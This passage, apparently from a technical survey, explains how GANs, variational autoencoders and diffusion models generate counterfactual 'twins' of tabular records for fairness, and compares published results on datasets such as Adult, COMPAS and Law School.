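| Mode | Weight | Mean | Standard deviation | Weight × density at 45 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time | 0.2 | 20 | 6 | 0.000002 | below 0.1% |
| Full-time | 0.5 | 40 | 2 | 0.0044 | 26% |
| Long hours | 0.3 | 50 | 8 | 0.0123 | 74% |

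The encoder picks a mode at random with these probabilities. Suppose it picks "long hours". It then records the choice as a one-hot vector $e = (0, 0, 1)$ and the position within the mode as

$$v = \frac{c - \mu_k}{4\sigma_k} = \frac{45 - 50}{4 \times 8} \approx -0.156$$

Dividing by four standard deviations puts nearly every value between −1 and 1. To decode, we reverse the formula: $50 + 32 \times (-0.156)$ gives 45 hours again. If the generator outputs the same mode and $v = -0.219$, the twin works 43 hours, and the difference of 2 hours is within the threshold of 2.45 hours.

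The random choice of mode is awkward for twins because two people who work the same hours can receive very different encodings. If the encoder had picked "full-time", the same 45 hours would have become $e = (0, 1, 0)$ and $v = 0.625$. In this example, two people who both work 45 hours have a 39 percent chance of receiving different modes. The generator can also make a large error by selecting the wrong mode. If it leaves $v$ at −0.156 but selects the full-time mode, the twin works 38.75 hours and breaches the threshold.

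The encoded record strings all these pieces together:

$$\tilde{x} = v_1 \oplus e_1 \oplus \dots \oplus v_{N_c} \oplus e_{N_c} \oplus d \oplus s$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means concatenation, $N_c$ is the number of continuous columns, $d$ holds the one-hot vectors of the discrete features, and $s$ holds those of the protected attributes.

### What the generator does

The generator $G$ takes the encoded record $\tilde{x}$, the protected attribute value $\bar{s}$ that the twin should have, and a vector $z$ of standard normal noise. For the married manager, $\bar{s}$ might be "never married". Different noise can produce different twins for the same record and $\bar{s}$. There may be several protected attributes, each with several values, as in the COMPAS experiments, where race and sex are both protected. A continuous attribute such as age has to be divided into bands first.

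The network is small, with two hidden layers of 256 units. Each hidden layer passes on its input along with its output, so later layers still receive the full original record. This makes copying easy, which is useful when most of the twin should match the record. A further layer produces a vector with the same layout as $\tilde{x}$. The positions $v$ go through tanh, which keeps them between −1 and 1.

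Categories are harder to generate because a network naturally produces a probability for each one, such as 0.5 for a bachelor's degree and 0.5 for a doctorate, and the method should avoid such mixtures. The fractions would also ruin the training. Real records encode categories using only zeros and ones, so, as Xu and colleagues explain, a discriminator could identify every fake by checking for fractions and would learn nothing about whether the person is realistic. Choosing the most probable category would remove the fractions but interfere with training, which adjusts the network's weights by calculating how a small change in each weight affects the loss. With a hard choice, a small change usually has no effect.

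Li and colleagues therefore use the Gumbel softmax of Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*. Given probabilities $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n$ for $n$ categories, it outputs

$$y_i = \frac{\exp\big((\log \pi_i + g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp\big((\log \pi_j + g_j)/\tau\big)}$$

Each $g_i$ is a random number from the Gumbel distribution, which we obtain by drawing $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and computing $-\log(-\log u)$. If we selected the category with the largest $\log \pi_i + g_i$, we would select each category with probability $\pi_i$. The formula is a smooth version of this selection, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how smooth it is.

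Suppose the network is undecided between the two degrees, and the random numbers are 0.9 for the bachelor's and 0.1 for the doctorate. At a temperature of 1, the output is 0.69 and 0.31. At 0.2, the temperature Li and colleagues use, it is 0.98 and 0.02, which is close to choosing only the bachelor's. Lower temperatures bring the output closer to a single category but make the training signal noisier. The output is never exactly one-hot at a positive temperature, so Jang and colleagues round it to a single category when they evaluate a trained model. Li and colleagues apply the Gumbel softmax to the discrete features, the protected attributes and the mode vectors.

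### How the discriminator learns what comparable means

Nothing in the generator refers to the thresholds $T_d$ and $T_c$. It learns about them only through the discriminator, whose examples are pairs. A real example consists of a record $x$, a comparable record $x'$ from the training data, and the difference between their encodings. In a generated example, the twin $\hat{x}$ replaces $x'$:

$$p_{\text{real}} = \tilde{x}' \oplus \tilde{x} \oplus (\tilde{x}' - \tilde{x}), \qquad p_{\text{fake}} = \hat{x} \oplus \tilde{x} \oplus (\hat{x} - \tilde{x})$$

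The discriminator could compute the difference from the two records, but supplying it directly makes it easier to use. In real pairs from Adult, at most one unprotected discrete feature differs. If the generator changes both the manager's occupation and his education, the difference has a pattern that never occurs in real pairs, and the discriminator can learn to give such pairs a low score.

The same mechanism can teach the generator not to label an unmarried man a husband. When a husband's record is paired with a real record of someone who has never been married, the two "relationship" entries always differ. The discriminator can therefore easily recognise a generated pair as fake if marital status changes but "relationship" does not.

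Li and colleagues could instead have added a penalty to the loss for every breach of a threshold. They prefer to leave the rule implicit so that the design also works for other definitions of comparability, as long as someone can supply real pairs that satisfy them. For example, a user who wanted payment history to match exactly in lending data would only have to select different pairs.

### The two training objectives

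Each training step starts from a real comparable pair, $x$ and $x'$. The generator receives $\tilde{x}$, the protected attribute $s_{x'}$ of the partner, and fresh noise, and produces $\hat{x} = G(\tilde{x} \oplus s_{x'} \oplus z)$. Training adjusts its weights to minimise

$$L_G = \mathbb{E}\big[\, \ell_{\text{CE}}(s_{\hat{x}}, s_{x'}) - D(p_{\text{fake}}) \,\big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over real comparable pairs, and $D$ is the discriminator's score, which is higher for pairs that look real. The loss $\ell_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy between the twin's protected attribute $s_{\hat{x}}$ and the requested one. For a single attribute it equals $-\log q$, where $q$ is the weight the output gives to the requested value. The penalty is 0.02 when $q$ is 0.98 and 2.3 when $q$ is 0.1.

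The partner $x'$ contributes its protected attribute and serves as a real example for the discriminator, but the generator need not reproduce $x'$. If the data pairs a 44-year-old husband with an unmarried 45-year-old, a generated twin aged 43 can be just as good a match.

The discriminator's weights change in alternation with the generator's, to minimise

$$L_D = \mathbb{E}\big[\, D(p_{\text{fake}}) - D(p_{\text{real}}) \,\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\, (\lVert \nabla D(\bar{p}) \rVert_2 - 1)^2 \,\big]$$

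Suppose the discriminator gives a real pair a score of 1.2 and a generated pair a score of 0.3. The first part of its loss is $0.3 - 1.2 = -0.9$. If the generator met the request with $q = 0.98$, the generator's loss is $0.02 - 0.3 = -0.28$. The generator can lower its loss by producing pairs with higher scores, while the discriminator can lower its loss by widening the gap between the scores of real and generated pairs.

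The term with $\lambda$ is the gradient penalty from *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017). Without it, the discriminator could reduce its loss without limit by scaling up all its scores. The penalty prevents this by keeping $\lVert \nabla D(\bar{p}) \rVert_2$, the length of the score's gradient, near 1. This length measures how steeply the score changes with the input at $\bar{p}$, a random point on the straight line between a real and a generated example. Gulrajani and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 10 in all their experiments.

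The best possible discriminator with steepness limited to 1 measures the Earthmover distance between real and generated examples, which Dwork and colleagues also used to compare groups of people. Training the generator then moves its pairs closer to the real ones. In the original GAN, the discriminator instead outputs the probability that an example is real. Once the discriminator becomes very good, small improvements in the generated examples hardly change that probability, so it provides almost no signal for improving the generator.

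Most of the evidence for the change comes from images. Gulrajani and colleagues trained 200 randomly chosen network designs with both the original objective and the gradient penalty version. At a medium standard of image quality, 147 designs succeeded only with the gradient penalty version, 42 with both, 11 with neither, and none with only the original objective. The benefit seems smaller on tables, where Xu and colleagues found that going back to the original objective lowered CTGAN's performance by 6.5 points.

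### Filtering the output

After training, Li and colleagues run every training record through the generator, once for each value of the protected attribute that the person does not have. They compare each output with the original and discard it if it breaches $T_d$ or $T_c$. They give the remaining outputs the original's label and add them to the training data. Repeating the pass with new noise yields more twins.

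The filter is necessary because many outputs fail. Li and colleagues tracked the share of comparable outputs during training, separately for each type of feature. For the protected attributes, the share quickly reached 100 percent, as expected, since the cross-entropy term trains them directly. For the other features, it levelled off around the 500th iteration and stayed lower for continuous features than for discrete ones. They attribute the gap to the more complex patterns in continuous data. The random choice of modes may also contribute.

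The number of twins in their experiments gives a rough idea of how many outputs survive. On Adult, they added twins in steps of about 45 percent of the training set's size. If each step is one or more full passes, as the regular spacing suggests, a pass yields fewer than one usable twin for every two records, even though it requests at least one for each.

The filter checks only the twin's distance from the original, not whether the twin could exist. An unmarried husband matches the married original in every unprotected feature, so he passes. Only the discriminator can keep such twins out of the training data, and Li and colleagues do not report how often it fails. Requiring the labels to match does not exclude them either, because the twin's label is copied from the original.

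The filter may also leave the augmented table with a smaller proportion of people with unusual combinations of features than the original. Fewer of their twins are likely to survive the filter, because the generator was trained on fewer similar records.

### A classifier trained only on twins

To find out how closely the twins resemble real data, Li and colleagues trained classifiers only on generated Adult records, as many as there were originals, and tested them on real people's records. They compared the twins with two other kinds of artificial data. One consisted of random records that matched only the basic format of each column. The other consisted of altered records produced during the training of SenSeI, a rival fairness method by Yurochkin and Sun that uses the kind of worst-case search described above.

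| Training data | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | F1 | High earners classified correctly (approx.) | Others classified correctly (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original records | 84.6% | 76.2% | 65.6% | 59% | 93% |
| Twins | 78.5% | 74.0% | 59.8% | 65% | 83% |
| SenSeI's altered records | 53.8% | 67.8% | 50.4% | 95% | 40% |
| Random records | 30.5% | 40.3% | 29.6% | 60% | 21% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy among high earners and the accuracy among everyone else. F1 combines the share of high earners that the classifier finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. Li and colleagues report only accuracy, balanced accuracy and F1. The last two columns can be calculated from accuracy and balanced accuracy, given that about a quarter of the people in Adult are high earners.

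The accuracy of 78.5 percent is only slightly better than the roughly 75 percent that a model would reach by predicting a low income for everyone. Balanced accuracy is more informative, because that same model would score only 50 percent. On this measure, the twins come within about two points of the original data. SenSeI's records also do much better on it than their accuracy suggests, because a classifier trained on them finds nearly all the high earners, although it also assigns a high income to most other people.

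The comparison supports the claim that the twins are more realistic than the altered records, but those records are a weak baseline. SenSeI selects them because they expose unfairness, and they were not designed to replace a training set.

A twin also has a large advantage over other synthetic data, because it starts as a real person, stays close to that person in every unprotected feature if it passes the filter, and keeps a real label. Xu and colleagues ran a similar test on Adult with CTGAN, which generates the whole record, including the label. F1 fell from 66.9 percent with real data to 60.1 percent with CTGAN's records, a loss of 6.8 points, compared with 5.7 points for twins. The two experiments used different classifiers, so the numbers are only roughly comparable, but one might have expected twins to do much better given their advantage.

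A more demanding baseline would use real records with their labels kept and their unprotected features changed at random within the thresholds. Such records might well train a good classifier, and generating them requires no neural network. Li and colleagues built them but used them only to compare fairness. The generated twins reduced unfairness more than the random ones, even when there were more than ten times as many random ones. That result is better evidence that the generator learned something useful than the accuracy of a classifier trained on twins alone.

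### The dependence on real pairs

The generator can learn only from existing comparable pairs, and some datasets have very few of the kind that matters. In the table below, "positive" pairs are those in which both people have the positive label.

| Dataset | Training records | Positive pairs | Negative pairs | Twins added, relative to training records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 30,162 | 739 | 38,826 | 45% |
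| COMPAS | 4,626 | 24,292 | 8,116 | 149% |
| Law School | 15,598 | 13,425 | 1,068 | 56% |
| OULAD | 16,177 | 33,747 | 5,869 | 523% |
| Dutch census | 45,315 | 1,460,028 | 1,301,376 | 205% |

The 739 positive pairs in Adult involve at most 1,478 people. About 7,500 people in the training data earn more than 50,000 dollars, so at least four in five of these high earners have no comparable partner, and the generator is never trained on their records. When it produces their twins, it has to extrapolate from people in other circumstances, mostly low earners. If training draws pairs at random, only about 77 of the 4,096 pairs in a typical batch are positive.

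The classifier was also most unfair among high earners. A logistic regression's scores for real comparable people in the test data differed by 32 points on average among high earners and by 10 points among low earners. The generator therefore has the least data to learn from in the group that most needs twins. The test data has the same shortage, with only 193 positive pairs.

The relationship column is part of the explanation. Dahal and Kacker measured the dependence between columns of Adult using mutual information, which is zero when one column provides no information about another. The strongest link was between marital status and relationship, at 0.73, and the next strongest was between relationship and sex, at 0.27. For most people, a change in marital status therefore uses up the single discrete difference that $T_d = 1$ allows.

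If the protected attribute determined two other columns, the people affected would have no pairs. In a medical dataset with sex as the protected attribute, a woman's record might include both a past pregnancy and a result from a test that only women take. Raising $T_d$ to 2 would help her, but because the threshold counts differences whether or not the protected attribute explains them, it would also let other people's twins differ in two features unrelated to sex, such as occupation and education.

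Li and colleagues needed a higher $T_c$ of 0.1 on Law School because of its continuous features. On a test marked out of 50, this would allow comparable students to be five marks apart instead of one. Even then, there were only 1,068 pairs of students who had failed the bar exam. Li and colleagues also use the looser threshold when they measure fairness, so some of the difference in scores they count as unfair on this dataset may reflect real differences in ability.

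Realistic twins may not require a network when the protected attribute is only weakly linked to other columns. Dahal and Kacker found no link stronger than 0.05 in their version of COMPAS, so they made twins by flipping only race or sex. They checked these twins against rules, extracted from the data, about which values occur together. All of the twins with a different race passed, as did 99.4 percent of those with a different sex. But adding a flipped twin of every record teaches a classifier little beyond ignoring the protected column, and such rules cannot detect that an arrest record may mean something different for a Black defendant than for a white one.

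Unlike Adult, the Dutch census has many real pairs, about 2.8 million, and both members of every pair are already in the training data with the same label. The generated twins still add weight to such comparisons, but they are much less necessary, because a training procedure could directly penalise differences in score between the members of each real pair.

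## Generating twins with an autoencoder

The GAN of Li and colleagues learns from real comparable pairs, which are scarce for some groups. An autoencoder learns from single records instead. Its encoder compresses a record into a short list of numbers called the latent code, and its decoder rebuilds the record from that code. To make a twin, we encode a record, then decode it with a different value of the protected attribute.

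### Encode, change, decode

Most of these generators are variational autoencoders (VAEs). For each record, the encoder outputs a normal distribution over codes, and we draw the code $h$ from it at random. The decoder receives $h$ and the protected attribute $s$ and outputs probabilities for the other features $x$. Researchers call such a model conditional, because the decoder's output depends on $s$ as well as on the code. Training minimises

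$$L = \mathbb{E}_{q(h \mid x)}\big[-\log p(x \mid h, s)\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big[q(h \mid x)\,\|\,p(h)\big]$$

The expectation is the reconstruction error. If the decoder gives a manager's true occupation a probability of 0.8, that column adds 0.22 to the error, and at a probability of 0.1 it adds 2.30. The KL divergence grows as the encoder's distribution $q$ moves away from a standard normal distribution $p(h)$, so it penalizes information in the code. If the encoder gave every record the standard normal distribution, the penalty would be zero, but the code would carry no information about the person.

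Suppose we encode the married manager from the earlier examples and decode with "never married". Ideally, the relationship column changes from "husband" to "not in family", the weekly hours perhaps shift a little, and everything else stays the same. But during training, the decoder only receives a code together with the attribute of the person it came from, so it is never trained on this swap.

### The old attribute stays in the code

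In theory, the KL term should keep marital status out of the code, because the decoder already receives it separately and storing it again increases the loss without improving the reconstruction. Grari, Lamprier and Detyniecki (2020) make this argument in *Adversarial Learning for Counterfactual Fairness*, but note that several research groups found information about the attribute leaking into the code anyway. This is understandable, since storing "husband" helps the decoder rebuild the record but also reveals that the person is married.

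A leak can make the twin too similar to the original. If the code contains "husband", the decoder can rebuild the relationship column from the code alone, whatever marital status we request. We then get an unmarried husband, as we would with a flip twin. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2020) point out in *Counterfactual Fairness with Disentangled Causal Effect Variational Autoencoder* that changing the attribute does not change the copy of it in the code.

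The decoder can also change too much. If a code that contains "married" is combined with the attribute "never married", the decoder receives an input that never occurred in training and may alter features that have nothing to do with marriage. Dahal and Kacker blame this mismatch for the needless changes that conditional autoencoders make. In the version they tested, the encoder also receives the original attribute, which makes it even easier for that attribute to leak into the code.

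### Removing it

One remedy is to penalise any difference between the groups' distributions of codes. The usual measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(h,h')] + \mathbb{E}[k(g,g')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(h,g)]$$

Here $h$ and $h'$ are the codes of two random people from one group, and $g$ and $g'$ are the codes of two random people from the other. The kernel $k$ measures how similar two codes are, for example by $\exp(-\lVert h-g \rVert^2/2)$, which is 1 for identical codes and close to 0 for distant ones. Suppose the code is a single number, 1 for every married person and 0 for everyone else. Similarity is then 1 within each group and 0.607 between them, so the penalty is $1 + 1 - 2 \times 0.607 \approx 0.787$. The penalty would be zero if both groups had the same distribution of codes.

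Grari and colleagues list several drawbacks. The kernel needs careful design, and a penalty that is too strong can lead the decoder to ignore the code. The method also has to collect the codes for each value of the protected attribute separately, which doesn't work for a continuous attribute such as age.

They prefer an adversary, a second network that learns to predict the protected attribute from the code. The encoder learns to make those predictions fail while still letting the decoder rebuild the record. This resembles a GAN, except that the adversary receives codes instead of records. The adversary can handle age directly, because a network can predict a number as easily as a category. But even if the adversary fails, the code may still contain the attribute, and a larger or better-trained network might find it.

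### Age goes out with marriage

Complete removal causes a different problem. Suppose the codes have exactly the same distribution in both groups, and the decoder $D$ reproduces each group's records faithfully. If we now decode the codes of married people with "never married", then

$$P\big(D(h, s') \mid s\big) = P\big(D(h, s') \mid s'\big) = P(x \mid s')$$

where $s$ is "married" and $s'$ is "never married". The first equality holds because the two groups' codes have the same distribution, and the second because the decoder is faithful. Taken together, the twins of married people therefore have the same distribution as real never-married people, in every column. Never-married people are younger on average, so the twins will be younger on average as well. The manager of 44 may get a twin of 30, although staying single does not make anyone younger.

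Kim and colleagues make the same objection to MMD penalties, which remove traits that are merely correlated with the attribute along with those it causes. In their example, a woman who attended a women-only school would have attended a different school had she been a man, but her year of birth would have been the same. They therefore use two codes, one for the features that the attribute influences and one for the rest, and keep only the first independent of the attribute. (*CAD-VAE* (2025) also uses separate codes, for images.) Someone must first decide which features the attribute influences, and this requires some of the causal knowledge that an autoencoder was supposed to make unnecessary.

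The sorting is unnecessary if nothing causes the protected attribute and no hidden factor influences both it and the other features. Every link between the attribute and a feature is then an effect of the attribute, and a twin should reflect all of them. This assumption is fairly plausible for sex and race, although the way people enter a dataset can also link these attributes to other features. It is clearly false for marital status, which depends on age.

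### CLAIRE

Ma, Zhang and Guo (2023), in *Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data*, assume that no other variable causes the protected attribute. Their system, CLAIRE, is an attempt to produce adjusted twins without anyone writing down a causal model. The encoder $\Psi$ receives the features $x$ and the label $y$, but not the protected attribute. The decoder receives the code and the attribute and rebuilds both $x$ and $y$. The basic loss is

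$$L_r = \mathbb{E}_{q(h \mid x, y)}\big[-\log p(x, y \mid h, s)\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big[q(h \mid x, y)\,\|\,p(h)\big]$$

CLAIRE comes in two versions, which differ in how they keep the attribute out of the code. CLAIRE-M matches distributions, by minimising

$$L_r + \alpha\, \frac{1}{N_p} \sum_{s \neq s'} \mathrm{MMD}\big(P(h \mid s),\, P(h \mid s')\big)$$

The sum runs over all $N_p$ pairs of groups. Ma and colleagues keep three racial groups in each dataset, which makes three pairs, and set the weight $\alpha$ to 2. CLAIRE-A instead has an adversary $C$ and solves

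$$\min_{\Psi, D}\; \max_{C}\;\; L_r + \alpha' \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \mathbb{E}\big[\log P(C(h) = s) \mid s\big]$$

where $S$ is the set of groups and $\alpha'$ is 1. The added term is the average log probability that the adversary gives to a person's true group. It is 0 for a perfect adversary and $\log(1/3) \approx -1.10$ for one that gives each of three groups an equal chance. The term averages over groups instead of people, so a small minority counts as much as the majority.

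After training, CLAIRE draws 20 codes for each record, decodes each code with every value of the protected attribute, and averages the results for each value. Averaging removes much of the random noise in a single draw. In tests on Law School with 1 to 100 draws, predictions became fairer as the number of draws rose. Averaging suits Law School, where the only features are college grades and an admission test score, but it is less suitable for categorical features. If 12 draws give a bachelor's degree and 8 give a doctorate, the average is 60 percent bachelor's degree and 40 percent doctorate. Li and colleagues used the Gumbel softmax to avoid this kind of blend. CLAIRE also has no thresholds and no filter, so a twin may be far from its original.

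Ma and colleagues train the classifier with a penalty on the difference between its internal representations of a record and its twin, instead of adding the twins to the training data. The table shows their results on real data, with race as the protected attribute. The Law School task here is to predict first-year grades, and its error is the root mean square error. The unfairness columns give the MMD between predictions for the same people with race set to different values.

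| Predictor | Law School error | Law School unfairness | Adult accuracy | Adult unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (same output for everyone) | 0.952 | 0 | 74.5% | 0 |
| Full (all features and race) | 0.896 | 259.7 | 81.5% | 50.5 |
| Attribute-blind (race deleted) | 0.909 | 39.1 | 80.9% | 16.8 |
| Causal model (method of Kusner and colleagues) | 0.932 | 4.31 | 74.5% | 3.58 |
| CLAIRE-M | 0.909 | 4.30 | 77.8% | 3.55 |
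| CLAIRE-A | 0.910 | 4.29 | 78.0% | 3.55 |

On Law School, CLAIRE predicts about as well as the attribute-blind model and is far fairer by this measure. On Adult, the adversarial version loses 3.5 percentage points of accuracy against the full model and 2.9 against the attribute-blind one. A constant predictor already gets 74.5 percent on Adult, and the full model gains only 7 points over that by using people's features. CLAIRE loses half of that gain, and the causal model's predictor loses all of it.

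CLAIRE makes predictions without a causal model, but Ma and colleagues needed causal models to measure how unfair those predictions were. They generated the test counterfactuals for Law School from the model that Kusner and colleagues proposed, and those for Adult from a published causal graph. They treated both models as true, so the accuracy of the unfairness scores depends on the accuracy of those models.

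Tian, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards counterfactual fairness through auxiliary variables*, later ran CLAIRE on the same two datasets and got weaker results. On Adult it reached 73.7 percent accuracy, compared with 72.4 for the constant predictor and 80.0 for the attribute-blind one. It was also less fair than the causal model's predictor on both datasets, with an MMD of 7.9 against 5.3 on Law School and 5.1 against 4.4 on Adult. Tian and colleagues were promoting a competing method, so they had less reason to tune CLAIRE carefully. But they appear to have measured fairness using twins from an autoencoder much like CLAIRE's, which should, if anything, have helped CLAIRE.

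The two papers also disagree on results that don't involve CLAIRE. For the causal model's predictor on Law School, Ma and colleagues report an Earthmover distance of 0.019 between predictions under different races, while Tian and colleagues report 3.98. Such scores can rank methods within one paper, but comparing them across papers would be unwise. Read cautiously, the results suggest that CLAIRE is much fairer than deleting the column but noticeably less accurate on Adult, and that its advantage over an explicit causal model is uncertain.

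### Flipping twice

An adversary can prevent the code from carrying the old attribute, but it does not check whether the twin is still recognisably the same person. Han, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DualFair*, add such a check. Their generator makes a twin, encodes the twin, and decodes it with the original attribute:

$$x \;\rightarrow\; \hat{x} = D(E(x), s') \;\rightarrow\; \tilde{x} = D(E(\hat{x}), s)$$

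The loss is lower the more closely the double-flipped record $\tilde{x}$ matches the original $x$. If the manager's unmarried twin had a generic office job, the second flip could not recover "manager", and the loss would rise. A low loss does not guarantee a sensible twin, however. A generator that turned every married manager into an unmarried clerk, and every unmarried clerk into a married manager, would still recover the original records perfectly.

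The check seems to help modestly. Han and colleagues measured its effect by training logistic regressions only on twins, with and without the check, and testing them on real people's records. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. On Adult, AUC was 0.89 with the check and 0.88 without it, compared with 0.91 for a model trained on the original records. The largest difference was on the German credit data, where AUC was 0.75 with the check and 0.71 without it. On law school data, the check made no difference to AUC and lowered F1 from 0.66 to 0.63.

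One of their published examples shows the problem with traits that are only correlated with the attribute. When the generator changes a person's sex in Adult, it changes the relationship column, as it should, but it also changes the person's age.

DualFair uses the twins to train a network that converts records into fairer representations for any later prediction task. The result most relevant to augmentation comes from one of its baselines, an ordinary logistic regression trained on the records and twins together. The twin gap here is the average difference between the predicted probabilities for a person and their twin.

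| Dataset and attribute | AUC: records only | AUC: records and twins | AUC: DualFair | Gap: records only | Gap: records and twins | Gap: DualFair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.906 | 0.902 | 0.800 | 0.081 | 0.057 | 0.064 |
| Adult, race | 0.906 | 0.905 | 0.807 | 0.077 | 0.049 | 0.036 |
| COMPAS, sex | 0.735 | 0.732 | 0.724 | 0.087 | 0.029 | 0.041 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.735 | 0.735 | 0.722 | 0.061 | 0.027 | 0.311 |
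| Law school, sex | 0.852 | 0.851 | 0.779 | 0.049 | 0.033 | 0.036 |
| Law school, race | 0.852 | 0.850 | 0.755 | 0.045 | 0.029 | 0.045 |
| German credit, sex | 0.758 | 0.725 | 0.729 | 0.177 | 0.142 | 0.145 |

Han and colleagues conclude that naively adding twins is not enough to deal with bias. Their group fairness results support this. On Adult, the average difference between men's and women's predictions fell only from 0.193 to 0.161 with twins, compared with 0.029 for DualFair. On the law school data, the difference between groups rose for both sex and race. But their results for the twin gap favour the naive approach, which shrank the gap in all seven cases, by between 20 and 67 percent, and left a smaller gap than DualFair in six. AUC fell by at most 0.003, except on the small German credit dataset.

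The main reservation is that the test twins seem to come from the same generator as the training twins. If so, the results show only that a classifier can learn to treat this generator's twins alike. If the generator wrongly makes people younger when it changes their sex, a classifier scores better on the test by ignoring the age difference too.

### When flipping the column is enough

Dahal and Kacker use an autoencoder only where they think it necessary. Their method, TabChange, first measures how strongly the protected attribute $A$ is linked to each other column $B$, using mutual information:

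$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\, \log \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

If no column's mutual information with the protected attribute exceeds 0.1, TabChange flips only that attribute. Otherwise, it trains an autoencoder with an adversary. Dahal and Kacker took the threshold from earlier work, and it is not especially strict. Two evenly split yes-or-no columns that agree in 72 percent of records have a mutual information of 0.1. Race in Adult is right at the threshold, with a mutual information of 0.1 with native country, so TabChange flips it without training an autoencoder.

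The autoencoder is simpler than a VAE because each record has a single fixed code. Its reconstruction loss is the squared error for numerical columns and the cross-entropy for categorical ones. The adversary's loss gives more weight to rare values of the attribute, since the adversary could otherwise do well by always predicting the most common one. Training concentrates on reconstruction for the first few epochs, then gradually raises the adversary's weight to a cap. When race and sex are changed together, the adversary has a separate output for each.

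Dahal and Kacker compared TabChange with a conditional VAE and with a diffusion model, a type of generator that learns to reverse the gradual addition of noise. They adapted TabDDPM, a diffusion model for tables that normally creates new records from pure noise. To edit an existing record, they add only part of the noise and then run the reverse process with the new protected attribute. After $t$ steps, a numerical value $x_0$ has become

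$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\; x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\;\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is standard normal noise and $\bar{\alpha}_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as $t$ increases. A categorical value survives with probability $\bar{\alpha}_t + (1-\bar{\alpha}_t)/K$ in a column with $K$ categories. In a column with 14 occupations, for instance, the manager is still a manager with probability 0.54 when $\bar{\alpha}_t$ is 0.5. With too little noise, the old attribute's traces remain, and with too much, the person disappears. Dahal and Kacker chose $t$ separately for each case by trying values from 200 to 800 on validation data.

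The tests covered 11 combinations of dataset and attribute, drawn from six real datasets and an artificial one called Simple. An algorithm extracted rules from the data about which values occur together. A twin is "retained" if it satisfies these rules, and "valid" if, in addition, no other method produced a retained twin closer to the original. Each cell below gives the results for the conditional VAE, the diffusion model and TabChange, in that order.

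| Dataset and attribute | TabChange's choice | Retained (%) | Mean distance | Valid (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACS Public Coverage, sex | Autoencoder | 99.9 / 76.8 / 99.1 | 2.34 / 3.87 / 4.52 | 97.4 / 1.3 / 1.5 |
| Adult, sex | Autoencoder | 100 / 82.8 / 99.8 | 3.47 / 3.87 / 2.75 | 32.8 / 4.8 / 63.9 |
| Bank Marketing, age | Autoencoder | 97.8 / 93.8 / 96.7 | 5.35 / 2.67 / 6.66 | 11 / 85.3 / 3.8 |
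| NLSB, sex | Autoencoder | 100 / 100 / 100 | 4.23 / 5.73 / 3.33 | 28.6 / 2.3 / 69.5 |
| Simple, race | Autoencoder | 99.6 / 65.2 / 98.4 | 2.26 / 2.24 / 2.18 | 49.5 / 26.1 / 26.8 |
| Simple, sex | Autoencoder | 99.4 / 42.2 / 97.7 | 2.76 / 2.26 / 2.64 | 32.2 / 24.7 / 44.1 |
| Adult, race | Flip | 99.9 / 98.4 / 100 | 3.26 / 2.18 / 1.41 | 0.7 / 1.7 / 100 |
| COMPAS, race | Flip | 99.7 / 99.8 / 100 | 2.36 / 2.09 / 1.41 | 12.2 / 3.8 / 100 |
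| COMPAS, sex | Flip | 99.6 / 99.9 / 99.4 | 2.28 / 2.37 / 1.41 | 12.2 / 3.8 / 99.4 |
| German credit, age | Flip | 79 / 45.5 / 43 | 8.08 / 3.45 / 1.41 | 32 / 10.5 / 43 |
| German credit, sex | Flip | 85 / 46 / 45 | 7.47 / 3.82 / 2 | 37.5 / 7.5 / 45 |

TabChange has the highest share of valid twins in 8 of the 11 cases, but in five of those eight it produces the twins by flipping. A flip changes as little as possible, so when it satisfies the rules, no other method can produce a twin closer to the original record. The valid share for flipping is therefore its retention rate, as the table shows. TabChange uses its autoencoder in the other six cases and has the highest share in three of them.

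TabChange loses most clearly to the conditional VAE on ACS Public Coverage, American census data in which sex is linked to a column on fertility. Only 1.5 percent of TabChange's twins were valid there, against 97.4 percent of the conditional VAE's. Nearly all of TabChange's twins obeyed the rules, but they were almost twice as far from their originals as the conditional VAE's were. A code that leaks the attribute can therefore produce better twins, even though removing the attribute is meant to improve them. Perhaps the adversary also removed traits that only happen to differ between men and women, and the decoder had to guess them.

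The results on German credit show a weakness in the test for deciding whether to flip. No column in that dataset has a mutual information above 0.04 with sex or age, yet fewer than half of the flipped records satisfied the rules. The test checks each column separately, so it can miss a link that appears only when several columns are combined. Some of the rules may also be coincidental, since the dataset has only 1,000 records. The conditional VAE retained 79 to 85 percent of its twins, but only by moving them four to six times as far from the originals.

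Flipping does have the practical advantage of needing no training, whereas changing sex in Adult took 46 minutes with TabChange's autoencoder, 18 with the conditional VAE and less than one with the diffusion model (not counting the search for $t$). The diffusion model also produced the most valid twins when Dahal and Kacker changed race and sex together in Adult, at 46 percent against 30 for TabChange, even though it retained only 62 percent.

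Dahal and Kacker designed TabChange for testing existing models and did not train any classifiers on its twins. The conclusion that "flipping is enough" is less useful for training than the table suggests, because adding a full set of flip twins does little more than deleting the protected column would.

### Newer diffusion models and language models

Recent diffusion models for tables mostly serve purposes other than generating twins. In *Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, Zhang, Barr and Paisley (2025) edit individual records to change a classifier's decision, for instance to show a rejected applicant what would have led to approval. At each denoising step, they nudge the record towards the desired decision and back towards the original, using the Gumbel softmax to handle categorical values. The same technique could presumably produce twins if the guiding classifier predicted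 marital status instead of loan approval, though they did not try this.

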